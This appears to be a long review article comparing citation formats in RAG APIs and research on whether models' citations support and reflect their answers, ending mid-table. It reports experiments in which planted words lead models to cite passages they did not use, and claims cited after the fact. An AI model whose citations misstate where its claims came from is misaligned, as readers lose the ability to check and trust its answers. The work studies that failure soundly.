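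A developer has to decide how much text each citation covers:

- A whole document is enough to show where an answer came from, but it isn't very precise.
- A block, such as one paragraph of a contract, is OpenAI's recommended default. It is usually easier for the model to cite than lines and more useful to the reader than a whole document.
- A range of lines shows the exact supporting text but is harder for the model to get right.

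OpenAI generally recommends that the model write only the identifier and that the developer's software work out the lines, even when the reader will see those lines highlighted. Asking the model for the identifier and the lines too early tends to cause more formatting errors. OpenAI also advises developers to keep its special characters, because they closely match the ones in its models' training. Unfamiliar formats lead to more mistakes, especially on complex tasks or when the model has little room to reason.

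A token mask that enforced the format would make most of this advice unnecessary, but the guide doesn't describe one. Instead, OpenAI relies on the model to follow instructions. The sample prompt includes "Never invent source IDs, line ranges, or block locators" and a rule to cite only sources that directly support the text. Both rules are still in the guide's November 2026 version.

The developer has to check the identifiers afterwards. In June 2026, OpenAI's guide included sample code for extracting citations from an answer. The code accepts any identifier made up of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, so turn9file99 passes even if the search returned only two files. It also accepts lines 900 to 950 of a three-line document. OpenAI tells developers to validate citations before displaying them, and looking up turn9file99 would fail, but the sample code doesn't include that lookup.

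The Python version of the code also appears to contain an escaping error, which makes it read a line range such as L8-L13 as a second source identifier. Comparing the identifiers with the list of retrieved sources would catch this too.

### Positions that mark the answer

Many interfaces return a start and an end position with each citation. Anthropic's positions locate a passage in the source document, while those from Cohere, Google and OpenAI's web search locate words in the model's own answer.

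*RAG Citations*, by Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, illustrates the company's citation format with a question about penguins. The developer supplies two short documents, one stating that emperor penguins are the tallest and the other that they live only in Antarctica. The answer links "Emperor penguins" to the first document and "Antarctica" to the second. Each citation's positions and "text" field refer to those words in the answer.

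Cohere also returns the source, but it returns the entire document the developer supplied without marking the relevant sentence. This works well for a one-sentence document but less well for a ten-page one. The words Cohere marks in the answer can also be too short to be a claim. "Antarctica" isn't true or false by itself, so whoever checks the citation has to decide which statement the document is supposed to support.

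When Cohere streams an answer piece by piece, it can produce citations in two ways. In "accurate" mode, the default, the model finishes the answer before adding citations. In "fast" mode, it adds them as it writes, which Cohere says makes them slightly less relevant. Cohere claims less for "accurate" mode than the name suggests, because the benefit it describes is a closer match between the citations' positions and the answer's final wording. Cohere gives no error rate for either mode.

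OpenAI's web search returns url_citation annotations. Each contains a page's address and title and two positions, but no text from the page. OpenAI's documentation explains that the positions count characters in the model's response, though elsewhere it describes them as the "location of the cited source", which could suggest positions on the web page.

Other companies have adopted this format. Parallel's *Citations*, the documentation for a web research service, gives an example answer stating that Jensen Huang has been the CEO of Nvidia since April 1993. The answer cites two pages for the same stretch of text, which covers both the job and the date, so a reader can't tell from the annotations whether each page supports both facts or only one. Parallel offers excerpts from its sources, but only through a separate API.

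Google's current interface for its Gemini models uses url_citation annotations as well. In Google's example, the answer "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final" links to a page on Al Jazeera's website. Google's sample code copies the marked words from the answer into a variable called cited_text and prints them under the label "Cited text". In Anthropic's interface, cited_text contains words from the source. A developer who confuses the two could show readers the model's own sentence as a quotation from Al Jazeera, and this false quotation would always match the claim exactly.

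An older Google format, called grounding metadata, uses two lists. The first contains "grounding chunks", which for web pages consist of an address and a title. The second matches segments of the answer to these chunks by number. Here too, the text in each segment comes from the answer, and Google counts its position in bytes. An accented letter can take up more than one byte, so a developer who counts characters instead may highlight the wrong words.

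Google defines a grounding chunk as "a piece of evidence that supports a claim made by the model", but the list of chunks can include sources that have no link to the answer. In *How to understand the JSON returned from Gemini with respect to citations*, lambdalove, a developer on Google's forum, posted a response with five chunks, only two of which were linked to a segment of the answer, and asked what the other three were for. Google's *GroundingSupport interface* applies the word "support" only to chunks whose numbers appear beside a segment. This reading is safer, but it still relies on Google's description of the link rather than a documented check. Both links in the forum post had confidence scores of about 0.99, which may mean that some software rates the match.

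### Lists of everything the search returned

Some interfaces don't link sources to claims. Cloudflare's AI Search retrieves chunks of a developer's documents, passes them to a model and returns the answer along with the chunks. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Show source citations in responses* turns every returned chunk into a citation. When the answer is streamed, the list of chunks arrives before the first word, so the list can't depend on what the model writes.

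The sample code can filter the list by a relevance score, and it labels any chunk that scores above 0.8 as "high" confidence. But the score measures how well the chunk matches the user's question, and a chunk can match closely and still contradict the answer. The code also displays only the first 200 characters of each chunk, which may not include the relevant part.

OpenAI's web search returns a similar list, separate from the citations. Its "sources" field contains every URL the model consulted, and OpenAI notes that it is often longer than the list of citations. The field is useful for finding out what the model could have read, as long as nobody presents it as evidence for particular claims.

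The main differences are as follows:

| Interface | What positions mark | Source text returned | Who chooses the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Citations | the source | the cited sentences or blocks | the model |
| OpenAI, formatting guide | the source, if the developer asks for lines | only if the developer looks it up | the model |
| OpenAI, web search | the answer | none | the model |
| Cohere | the answer | the whole supplied document | the model |
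| Google, web search | the answer | none | the model, by Google's account |
| Cloudflare, AI Search | nothing | every retrieved chunk | nobody; the search fills the list |

If the model in the blood-pressure example wrongly cites the registry entry for the 9 mmHg figure, Anthropic's interface returns the irrelevant sentence, and Cohere's returns the whole entry. With a url_citation, the reader gets a link and a highlighted claim, and has to open the page and search it for a figure that isn't there. Cloudflare's list would include the registry entry, the journal article and the regulator's summary, and the reader would have to work out which supports the figure.

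### Promises about use

Some of the companies' wording implies that the model used the cited text, not just that the text supports the answer. Anthropic's launch announcement described citations as references to the passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". OpenAI describes the positions in a url_citation as the places where the sources "were used". According to Cohere, citations in fast mode appear "at the exact moment the model uses" a piece of outside information.

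None of these companies' documentation describes measuring a source's influence on the answer. The interfaces record that the model attached a source to some words. In Cohere's default mode, the model chooses every citation after it has finished the answer, so any of them could be a post-rationalisation. To find out whether a document influenced the answer, a developer has to remove or change it and see whether the answer changes.

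## Benchmarks in which only supplied passages can be cited

Researchers have measured how often a valid citation fails to support its claim, using benchmarks that give a model a fixed set of passages and score only the citations to them. Company documentation doesn't show this rate.

### ALCE and the first support scores

An early and influential example is ALCE, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), nine later studies reused it as a benchmark. The model receives a question and a few numbered passages of 100 words each, and has to put the numbers of the supporting passages after each statement. The questions come from three collections:

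- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions that Wikipedia can answer.
- QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list.
- ELI5 has "how" and "why" questions from a Reddit forum.

In ALCE's task definition, every citation is a passage from the collection the system searches, so the benchmark needs no score for existence. It measures support instead, with an entailment check. A model with 11 billion parameters, called TRUE, reads the cited text and the statement and outputs 1 if the statement follows from the text and 0 if it doesn't. Gao and colleagues derive two scores from this:

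- Citation recall is scored per statement. A statement gets 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it.
- Citation precision is scored per citation. A citation gets 1 if its statement passed the recall test and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it doesn't entail the statement alone and the other citations still do without it.

Suppose the model in the blood-pressure example cites both the journal article and the registry entry for the 9 mmHg figure. Recall is 1 because the two passages together contain the figure. The article citation gets a precision of 1 and the registry citation gets 0, because the article supports the figure on its own. If the model cites only the registry entry, both recall and precision are 0. If it cites only the regulator's summary, both are 1 even though the summary had no effect on the answer, because ALCE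 measures whether the cited passages support the claim and can't detect whether the model used them.

With five passages, the version of ChatGPT available in early 2023 reached a citation recall of 73.6% on ASQA, 51.1% on ELI5 and 20.5% on QAMPARI. GPT-4 reached 68.5%, 44.0% and 25.9%. About half of the statements on ELI5 lacked full support even though the model had real passages to cite. These models are long outdated, but this result explains why researchers turned to the question of whether cited passages support the statements. Some of the failures came from the search, because the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the answers ASQA expects.

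Gao and colleagues tested a shortcut in which the system copies the first two sentences of the top passage and cites that passage. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the answers missed most of what the questions asked for. The ALCE benchmark therefore scores correctness separately from citation quality.

The entailment check matched human judgments on recall 85.1% of the time, but it was less reliable when a system had used it to choose its answers. In one experiment, software sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On ASQA, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6. The gap was smaller on ELI5, where automatic recall rose by 10.2 points and human-judged recall by 8.9. Scores are probably inflated in the same way for any system tuned with the check that later grades it.

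### ReClaim writes the reference first

In ALCE's standard setup, the model writes a statement and then adds the number. ReClaim, the system of Xia and colleagues, reverses this and uses two separately trained models:

1. Software splits the retrieved passages into sentences and stores them in a prefix tree.
2. The first model reads the question, the passages and the answer so far. It copies a sentence by following the tree, always taking the most probable allowed token. At the end of the sentence, it can copy another one or stop.
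3. The second model reads the references and claims written so far, including the new reference, but not the passages. It writes the next claim.
4. The two models alternate until the answer is complete.

Both models start from Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. To build the training data, Xia and colleagues had a much larger model split existing answers into clauses and find the smallest set of source sentences that supported each clause. They ran an entailment check and threw out every example in which a clause scored below 0.8. They used the remaining examples, about 13,200, to train the first model to pick references and the second to write the claims.

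The paper also tests other ways of citing with Llama 3 8B. The scores below give the percentage of claims entailed by their citations, which corresponds to ALCE's recall:

| When the citation is chosen | ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an answer from memory | 13.7 | 17.4 | 11.2 |
| After an answer written from five passages | 52.1 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| During writing, as a number | 54.7 | 42.8 | 51.4 |
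| Before each claim, prompted | 77.7 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| Before each claim, one trained model | 68.2 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Before each claim, two trained models | 92.1 | 89.9 | 90.1 |

All of these systems had to cite from the same five passages, except in the first row, where software searched 100 passages for a match. ReClaim's citations were about 22% as long as those of the ALCE method, so a reader has much less text to check.

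### Whether the order makes the difference

Llama scored 23 to 36 points higher when prompted to write the reference first than when it added a citation number while writing. The same change raised ChatGPT's score by about 11 points on ELI5 and 6 on ExpertQA, but lowered it by 2 on ASQA.

These gains are hard to interpret because the prompted version had no prefix tree, and only 72% to 78% of its quoted text matched the passages. The entailment check compared each claim with whatever the model presented as a quotation, so a claim could pass because altered text supported it. The single trained model had to copy exactly and scored about 10 points lower. Xia and colleagues conclude that it didn't learn from training to write claims from the reference alone. The tree may also have stopped it from adjusting a quotation to suit the claim it was about to write.

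Using two trained models instead of one added another 20 to 24 points. The main difference is that the second model in the pair isn't given the passages and was trained only to write claims from references. Both versions write the reference before the claim, so that order can't explain the gain.

One of the paper's further experiments suggests that narrowing the model's input greatly increases the share of its claims that are entailed. Xia and colleagues replaced the trained claim writer with an untrained Llama and told it to summarize the latest reference. Between 94.5% and 97.7% of its claims were entailed, a higher share than with the full system. When the untrained model also received the earlier claims and had to continue them, the share fell to between 59.9% and 70.5%. However, the answers made from summaries alone were disjointed, and on ASQA they contained only 33.0% of the expected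 short answers, compared with 53.5% for the full system.

Choosing the quotation before writing the claim matters mostly because the system can then withhold everything else from the claim writer, including passages from which the model might add details without citing them.

This only partly addresses the cause of post-rationalisation. The question is already in the model's input when it picks a reference, so it may already favour an answer from memory and pick a sentence that fits. *How Do LLMs Cite?* gives a reason to doubt that models choose sources carefully. In Llama-3.1-8B, the decision to add a citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document, and the model's internal representation of the answer wasn't among the most decisive factors. That experiment used single short documents and citations placed after the answer, so it doesn't test ReClaim's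 order. But if similar name matching guides the choice of a reference, making the choice earlier won't improve it.

Choosing the sentence before writing the claim does change what happens after a mistake. Suppose ReClaim picks the registry's sentence "Primary outcome: change in systolic pressure at week twelve." A claim writer given only this sentence may well write that the trial measured systolic pressure at week twelve. The citation supports that claim, but the reader still doesn't know whether the drug works.

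ReClaim's results with poorer passages follow this pattern. Its main tests on ASQA and ELI5 used passages selected because they contained the answers. When Xia and colleagues used the top five search results for ELI5 instead, the share of key points that the answers included fell from 17.8% to 6.5%, while the share of supported claims only fell from 89.9% to 89.4%. Readers couldn't tell from the support score alone that the answers had become much less useful.

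Even with good passages, 8% to 10% of ReClaim's claims did not follow from the sentences quoted for them. On ELI5 and ExpertQA, about a third of the quoted sentences were redundant. ReClaim also has to attach a reference to every claim, even those that don't need one, and the copied sentences often more than double the output's length. Xia and colleagues acknowledge both problems and expect the method to struggle with conclusions that depend on several sources.

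ReClaim's reported 90% is probably somewhat too high, because the same entailment model filtered the training data and graded the results. A separate check with GPT-4o-mini also ranked ReClaim first, so at least some of the gain is probably real. But that check compared the answers with the full passages, and a claim can agree with a passage without following from the sentence quoted next to it.

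Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, tested a similar idea with Google's Gemini model. The model selects short spans from the documents, groups them into planned sentences, and then writes one sentence for each group. On question answering, the citations entailed 78.7% or 89.3% of the sentences, depending on the version, compared with 49.8% for ALCE's method. On summarization, ALCE's method scored higher, at 88.7% compared with 79.5% or 72.8% for the new method.

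Two differences between the tasks may explain some of this. ALCE's method left 26.9% of sentences in the answers without a citation but only 3.4% in the summaries. It also cites whole documents, so its citations in the summaries covered an average of 844 tokens per sentence, compared with fewer than 100 for the new method. The more text a citation covers, the more likely it is to contain support for the sentence, which gives long citations an advantage in this score. But the reader then has to find the supporting words, and Slobodkin and colleagues report that their short spans cut the effort of checking by more than half.

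### Citing during or after writing

When a system adds citations after writing, the text may say things that no passage contains. In ALCE, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then used software to attach the best match among 100 passages to each statement. On ELI5, the answers from memory covered more key points than those written from passages (18.6% against 12.0%), but their citation recall was lower (15.5% against 51.1%). Many of the statements were correct but didn't resemble any retrieved passage.

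Results are better when the model has the passages while it drafts. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during and after writing on four datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B in most of the systems. The results for the versions with retrieval were as follows, in percent:

| Dataset | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
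|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

Correctness combines the precision and recall of the citations, measured against a list of reference citations. Coverage is the share of those reference citations that appear in the response. Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage than citing during writing on all four datasets, but higher correctness only on ALCE. Human raters found every claim supported in 78% of the responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses and citing during writing where precision matters most.

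The evidence doesn't fully support the recommendation, because the two methods didn't always have the same task. On REASONS, for example, the system that cited during writing had to rewrite a sentence using a pool of titles, while the other system attached citations to existing text. Coverage also has almost the same definition as citation recall, yet the paper reports quite different values for them.

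Saxena and colleagues report a result on ALCE that looks like an error. Adding citations after writing the answer, without any retrieval, scored 88.1% for correctness with perfect precision, while adding retrieval lowered correctness to 34.0%. They don't explain this exception to their conclusion that retrieval is the main driver of citation quality, and their human ratings are averages that include methods without retrieval.

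Xia and colleagues found the opposite with Llama and the same five passages: citing afterwards scored 3 to 15 points lower than citing during writing. Methods of citing afterwards also vary widely, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace sources from a model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns, and *VeriCite* (2025) adds verification to the process.

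### FullCite: the same models with and without the restriction

Yeginbergen and colleagues provide a more direct test of the restriction itself. They ran their system, FullCite, with two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on 678 biomedical questions from BioASQ, 580 from ASQA and 1,519 from ExpertQA. Each model cited in three ways:

- In the prompted version, an instruction asks for a document label and a verbatim quotation, and nothing enforces either.
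- In the constrained version, the automaton described earlier enforces both.
- In the post-hoc version, the model writes its citations along with the answer, and software then replaces each slightly inaccurate quotation with the most similar text in the named document. At least 70% of the words have to overlap.

"Post-hoc" therefore means repairing a citation here. In Saxena and colleagues' study, it means adding one to a finished draft.

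The scores compare the citations with reference answers. Doc-F1 measures whether the model cited the right documents, and Snippet-F1 measures how closely its quotations match the "gold" spans that annotators marked as evidence. Each cell gives the prompted, constrained and post-hoc scores in that order:

| Dataset and model | Doc-F1 | Snippet-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Qwen | 33.87 / 74.59 / 80.98 | 12.80 / 55.11 / 61.87 |
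| ASQA, Gemma | 18.16 / 39.43 / 53.17 | 12.42 / 29.99 / 41.80 |
| BioASQ, Qwen | 58.08 / 43.37 / 49.25 | 6.18 / 17.35 / 24.23 |
| BioASQ, Gemma | 36.57 / 38.91 / 43.37 | 28.84 / 20.76 / 20.90 |
| ExpertQA, Qwen | 56.42 / 65.80 / 53.92 | 5.56 / 27.23 / 28.44 |
| ExpertQA, Gemma | 42.15 / 56.06 / 44.18 | 16.01 / 27.34 / 30.13 |

The restriction helped most on ASQA, where Qwen's Snippet-F1 rose from 12.80 to 55.11. But ASQA questions came with only 1.6 documents on average, so a model had little chance of picking the wrong one. The low scores under prompting probably reflect missing citations more than bad ones, and part of the gain comes from making the model cite at all.

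On BioASQ, Qwen quoted better under the restriction, but its Doc-F1 fell from 58.08 to 43.37. It may have missed more relevant documents rather than cited more wrong ones. Yeginbergen and colleagues note that the models rarely cite all the relevant documents, and a model that cites one of five relevant documents and no wrong ones gets a Doc-F1 of only 33. Gemma's Doc-F1 on BioASQ rose slightly under the restriction, but its Snippet-F1 dropped from 28.84 to 20.76.

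Repairing quotations after generation gave a higher Snippet-F1 than constrained decoding in all six comparisons, though sometimes by very little. In an example from the paper that shows why, a source mentions "culturally responsible learning environments," but the model wrote "culturally responsive." Constrained decoding would reject the quotation at that word and start over, while the repair method finds the original sentence and restores it.

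The repair can't correct the claim, though. Suppose a source reads "We found no evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure in patients over 75," and the model drops "no" from its quotation and claims that the drug works. Thirteen of the 14 words still match, so the software would restore the original sentence and leave it next to a claim it contradicts.

On ASQA, the post-hoc version refused to answer after three failed retries in 41.7% of cases and the constrained version in 56.6%, compared with a refusal rate of 0.2% for prompting. Yeginbergen and colleagues suspect that the documents lacked explicit evidence, which would make the refusals correct, although they had already removed about 350 ASQA questions for that reason.

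The refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. If 56.6% of an ASQA run were refusals and each counted as zero, its Doc-F1 couldn't exceed 43.4, yet Qwen's is 74.59. Either the refusal rates come mainly from Gemma, which would fit its Doc-F1 of 39.43, or the scores exclude refusals. If they exclude refusals, the constrained version was graded on fewer and probably easier questions.

The restriction also affected the answers. On BioASQ's yes/no questions, the prompted models had the best F1 score, 81.77 against 63.88 under the restriction, but they cited a source only 35.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for the other versions. Yeginbergen and colleagues dismiss this advantage because most of the answers had no citations, but a citation hardly makes a wrong answer better for the reader than a correct uncited one.

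### Matching, resembling and supporting

Doc-F1 and Snippet-F1 compare the citation with what the annotators chose for the question as a whole, without considering the claim. FullCite therefore has a third score, semantic similarity, which uses a small language model to turn the claim and the quotation into vectors and measure how close they are. None of the three scores tests whether the quotation supports the claim.

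An extension of the blood-pressure example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose an annotator marked the journal article's sentence about the 9 mmHg difference as the gold span:

| Claim and quotation | Matches the gold span | Resembles the claim | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "9 mmHg," with the article's sentence | yes | yes | yes |
| "9 mmHg," with the regulator's differently worded sentence | no | yes | yes |
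| "19 mmHg," with the article's sentence | yes | yes | no |
| "9 mmHg," with a sentence about diastolic pressure | no | yes | no |

Snippet-F1 and similarity also disagree in practice. One baseline in the FullCite paper writes the answer first, then searches the documents for matching sentences. On ASQA, it had the highest Snippet-F1 of all the systems (75.07) but the lowest similarity (42.93). It often found the sentence the annotators wanted, but that sentence had little in common with the claim it was cited for. Under the restriction, Qwen's similarity on ASQA fell from 56.55 to 51.60 while its Snippet-F1 quadrupled.

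A quotation can also lose points for differing from the gold spans, which are only one reasonable choice of evidence. For ASQA and ExpertQA, GPT-5.4-mini extracted the spans and the researchers revised them by hand. On BioASQ, which has human annotations, spans extracted in the same way reached a word-overlap score of 85% against those annotations.

To measure support directly, Yeginbergen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate it from 1 to 5, counting a 4 or 5 as full support. The average ratings were high for every version and dataset, and highest for the post-hoc version. But a judge model can only rate citations that exist, so leaving difficult claims uncited does not lower a version's rating.

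Two of the researchers also rated 50 examples. With a sample this small, if 45 of the 50 citations were supported, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. All 50 came from Gemma's post-hoc version, so we can't tell from them whether people would find constrained citations better supported than prompted ones. The raters most often disagreed about whether a citation deserved a 1 or a 2, both of which count as no support.

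The paper acknowledges most of these limits. It says that similarity scores are probably inflated because the model writes the claim and the quotation together, which can make them similar even when the quotation doesn't support the claim. It also notes that the automatic scores don't fully capture support, that the human check was small and that larger or proprietary models may behave differently. FullCite is good evidence that a restriction can bring quotations closer to the annotators' choices, at least on some datasets, but much weaker evidence that it makes claims better supported.

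### A preference for the first documents

FullCite supplied five documents with each BioASQ question. With prompting alone, 81.8% of citations went to the first two, compared with 40% if they had been spread evenly. Restricting the citations made no real difference, as the share was 83.9% with constrained decoding, which leaves all five labels available, and 82.3% with repair.

FullCite's models favored documents at the beginning of the input, which Yeginbergen and colleagues link to the "lost in the middle" effect. The fit is only partial, because *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarizes that effect as models doing best when the relevant information is at the beginning or the end. The result also doesn't establish that position was the cause, because the first documents may have been the most relevant ones. Shuffling the documents would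 show whether the citations follow the content or the position.

*Lost at the End* (2026) reports a test of this kind for questions about images. The researchers shuffled the passages so that the search engine's top result was no longer always first, then checked which wrong passages misled the model. On one dataset, the passage in first place misled the model 4.42 times as often as chance would predict, while the top search result did so no more often than chance. A second dataset gave similar figures (3.83 and 1.01 times). The effect came from a passage's position rather than its search rank, but the test measured wrong answers, not citations.

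Other results suggest that position bias depends on the model and the prompt. In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B had the strongest bias of the models tested, while the Llama 3 models were more resistant. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) found that models relied more on the first documents when the prompt presented the documents as a ranked list, but could avoid this preference under other orderings. Some of what looks like bias may therefore be a reasonable response to being told that the best documents come first.

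## Experiments on whether the model used the passage it cites

The benchmarks in the previous section don't measure whether a cited passage affected the answer. To find out, researchers alter the passages, ask the model the same question again and see what changes.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tests of whether a citation is faithful, meaning that the cited document influenced the claim. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, for example from memory. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citations should also stay the same.

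### Planting an answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents. Each question came with five Wikipedia passages. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
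2. Software copies the cited words, "Carl Weathers", to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for them.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. Software checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same words.

In this example, the altered passage was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the actor's name made no sense at the end of it. The model cited it anyway, alongside the two original passages. The full results, for answers that repeated the original words, were as follows:

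| Altered passage | Answers | Cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, from another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited in the first answer for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract concludes that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is too strong. The 57% is the share of cases in which planted words led the model to cite a passage, and in ordinary use nobody copies the answer into another passage. Matching words do occur naturally, though, and a model could cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife for the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany because the passage contains the word "Berlin".

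Command R+ also cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered passage without dropping another document. Cohere's prompt has the model write the answer first without citations and then again with them, so the answer already exists when the model adds the citations.

### A control and a harder test

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The model could therefore cite the altered passage only in place of the original.

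When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, which came from an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was unchanged.

Any edit can affect a model's output, so some citations might have moved even without the planted words. To account for this, Khan and Bhuyan compared each altered input with a control that lacked the words:

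effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

If the passage was in the retrieved set from the start and the model hadn't cited it, the second term is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model, which always picks the most probable token, repeats its original answer. If the passage came from another question, the researchers had to measure the second term. Across all the models tested, it was 17 citations in 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

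The effects for the Qwen model, after subtracting the control, were as follows:

| Dataset | Words planted in a retrieved, uncited passage | Words planted in an unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, which fits two of the three datasets. The rate across all three, calculated from their counts, is 12.9%, closer to one in eight. They also report a pooled rate of 10.7% for all four datasets, but their counts give 8.6%.

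The control makes the biggest difference when the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. If software counts a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cites such passages 100% of the time without the planted words, because the researchers picked passages that it had already cited. With the planted words, the figure is 79% to 90%, which would look like a huge effect without the control. Wallat and colleagues probably avoided this mistake, since they describe counting only citations for the planted words.

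### Whether the planted words lend support

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of their results. A model that cites the altered passage may simply be following instructions, because the prompt tells it to answer only from the passages and the edited passage does contain words from the claim. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check any of these cases by hand.

How much support the added words provide depends on the passage. "Carl Weathers" at the end of a text about Nixon supports nothing. "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a text about the Joker comes closer to supporting a claim, because a reader can guess the missing word, though not the film. On Natural Questions, all five passages came from the same document for 37% of the questions. In those cases, an uncited passage may already have been about the right subject, and four more words could have completed a real statement of the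 fact.

Khan and Bhuyan warn that a reader who opens the altered passage will find the claim's wording there and feel reassured. Their warning partly undercuts their interpretation, because if a careful reader would accept the passage as evidence, it supports the claim to some degree, even though the researchers inserted that wording.

Wallat and colleagues tried to settle the question with a further experiment, which isn't in the first version of their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They took the cases in which Command R+ had cited an altered passage and gave the model only that passage. It produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of these cases, compared with about 30% to 40% when it was given passages it had originally cited. They conclude that most altered passages don't contain the claim.

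That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The original passages failed to bring back the statement more than half the time, so a failure doesn't show that a passage lacks the claim. A success is also weak evidence, because the answer might have come from the model's training.

The unrelated passages provide the best evidence, because little else in them relates to the planted words. Command R+ cited them in 12% of cases, and Qwen in 2.1% to 10.8%. So these models sometimes cite a passage just because it contains matching words. The higher rates for related passages probably include some cases of real support, but neither study shows how many.

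Planting shows how a model chooses labels, but finding out where it got its facts takes a different experiment. When a citation moves for no good reason, Qwen may have read Ledger's name in passage 1 and then picked a label by matching words, or it may have remembered who was in the film. It could end up citing the cartoon in either case. Even if the citation doesn't move, the model may have answered from memory and found passage 1 the best match both times.

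### Rewarding correct answers

Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, and training makes the behavior that led to correct answers more likely. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this also improves citations in three open-weight agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model. They turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages.

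The effect of planting words in a retrieved, uncited passage was as follows:

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did significantly better than the original model. The only significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). That difference was no longer significant when the researchers used unrelated passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

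Khan and Bhuyan calculate that their design had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 percentage points, which is large compared with the rates in the table. An improvement of that size would halve the original rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID and cut it by three quarters on QAMPARI. It is impossible on RAGTruth, where the rate starts at 2.9%, although the larger sample there can reveal smaller differences. They write in their abstract that rewarding correct answers "buys nothing in citation faithfulness", but the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

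Still, there is good reason to expect little improvement, because an agent that finds the right answer but attaches the wrong label gets the full reward. The reward depends on the final answer and, for R-Search, on steps in the search.

The agents were given fixed passages and may behave differently when they do their own searching. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the researchers tested its citations on a different selection of answers. They also had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so they could not isolate the effect of the rewards.

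Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would encourage the right behavior more directly than rewarding correct answers does. But they always put the words at the end of a passage. If training did the same, the model could learn to ignore the last few words instead of reading the passage. Varying the position would make that shortcut less useful.

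### Changing a fact in every passage

To find out where a fact came from, researchers can make the passages contradict what the model learned in training. In the blood-pressure example, they would change 9 mmHg to 14 mmHg in both the journal article and the regulator's summary, then repeat the question. If the model now writes 14, it took the number from the passages, but if it still writes 9, the number most likely came from training.

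Abbas, Zia and Windridge call this counterfactual value substitution in *Cited but Unused*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the new answer contains the false value, count the claim as coming from context. If it contains the original value, count it as coming from memory. If it contains neither, discard it.

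They applied this to six models with 800 questions from ASQA and five passages per question. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters:

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Context claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
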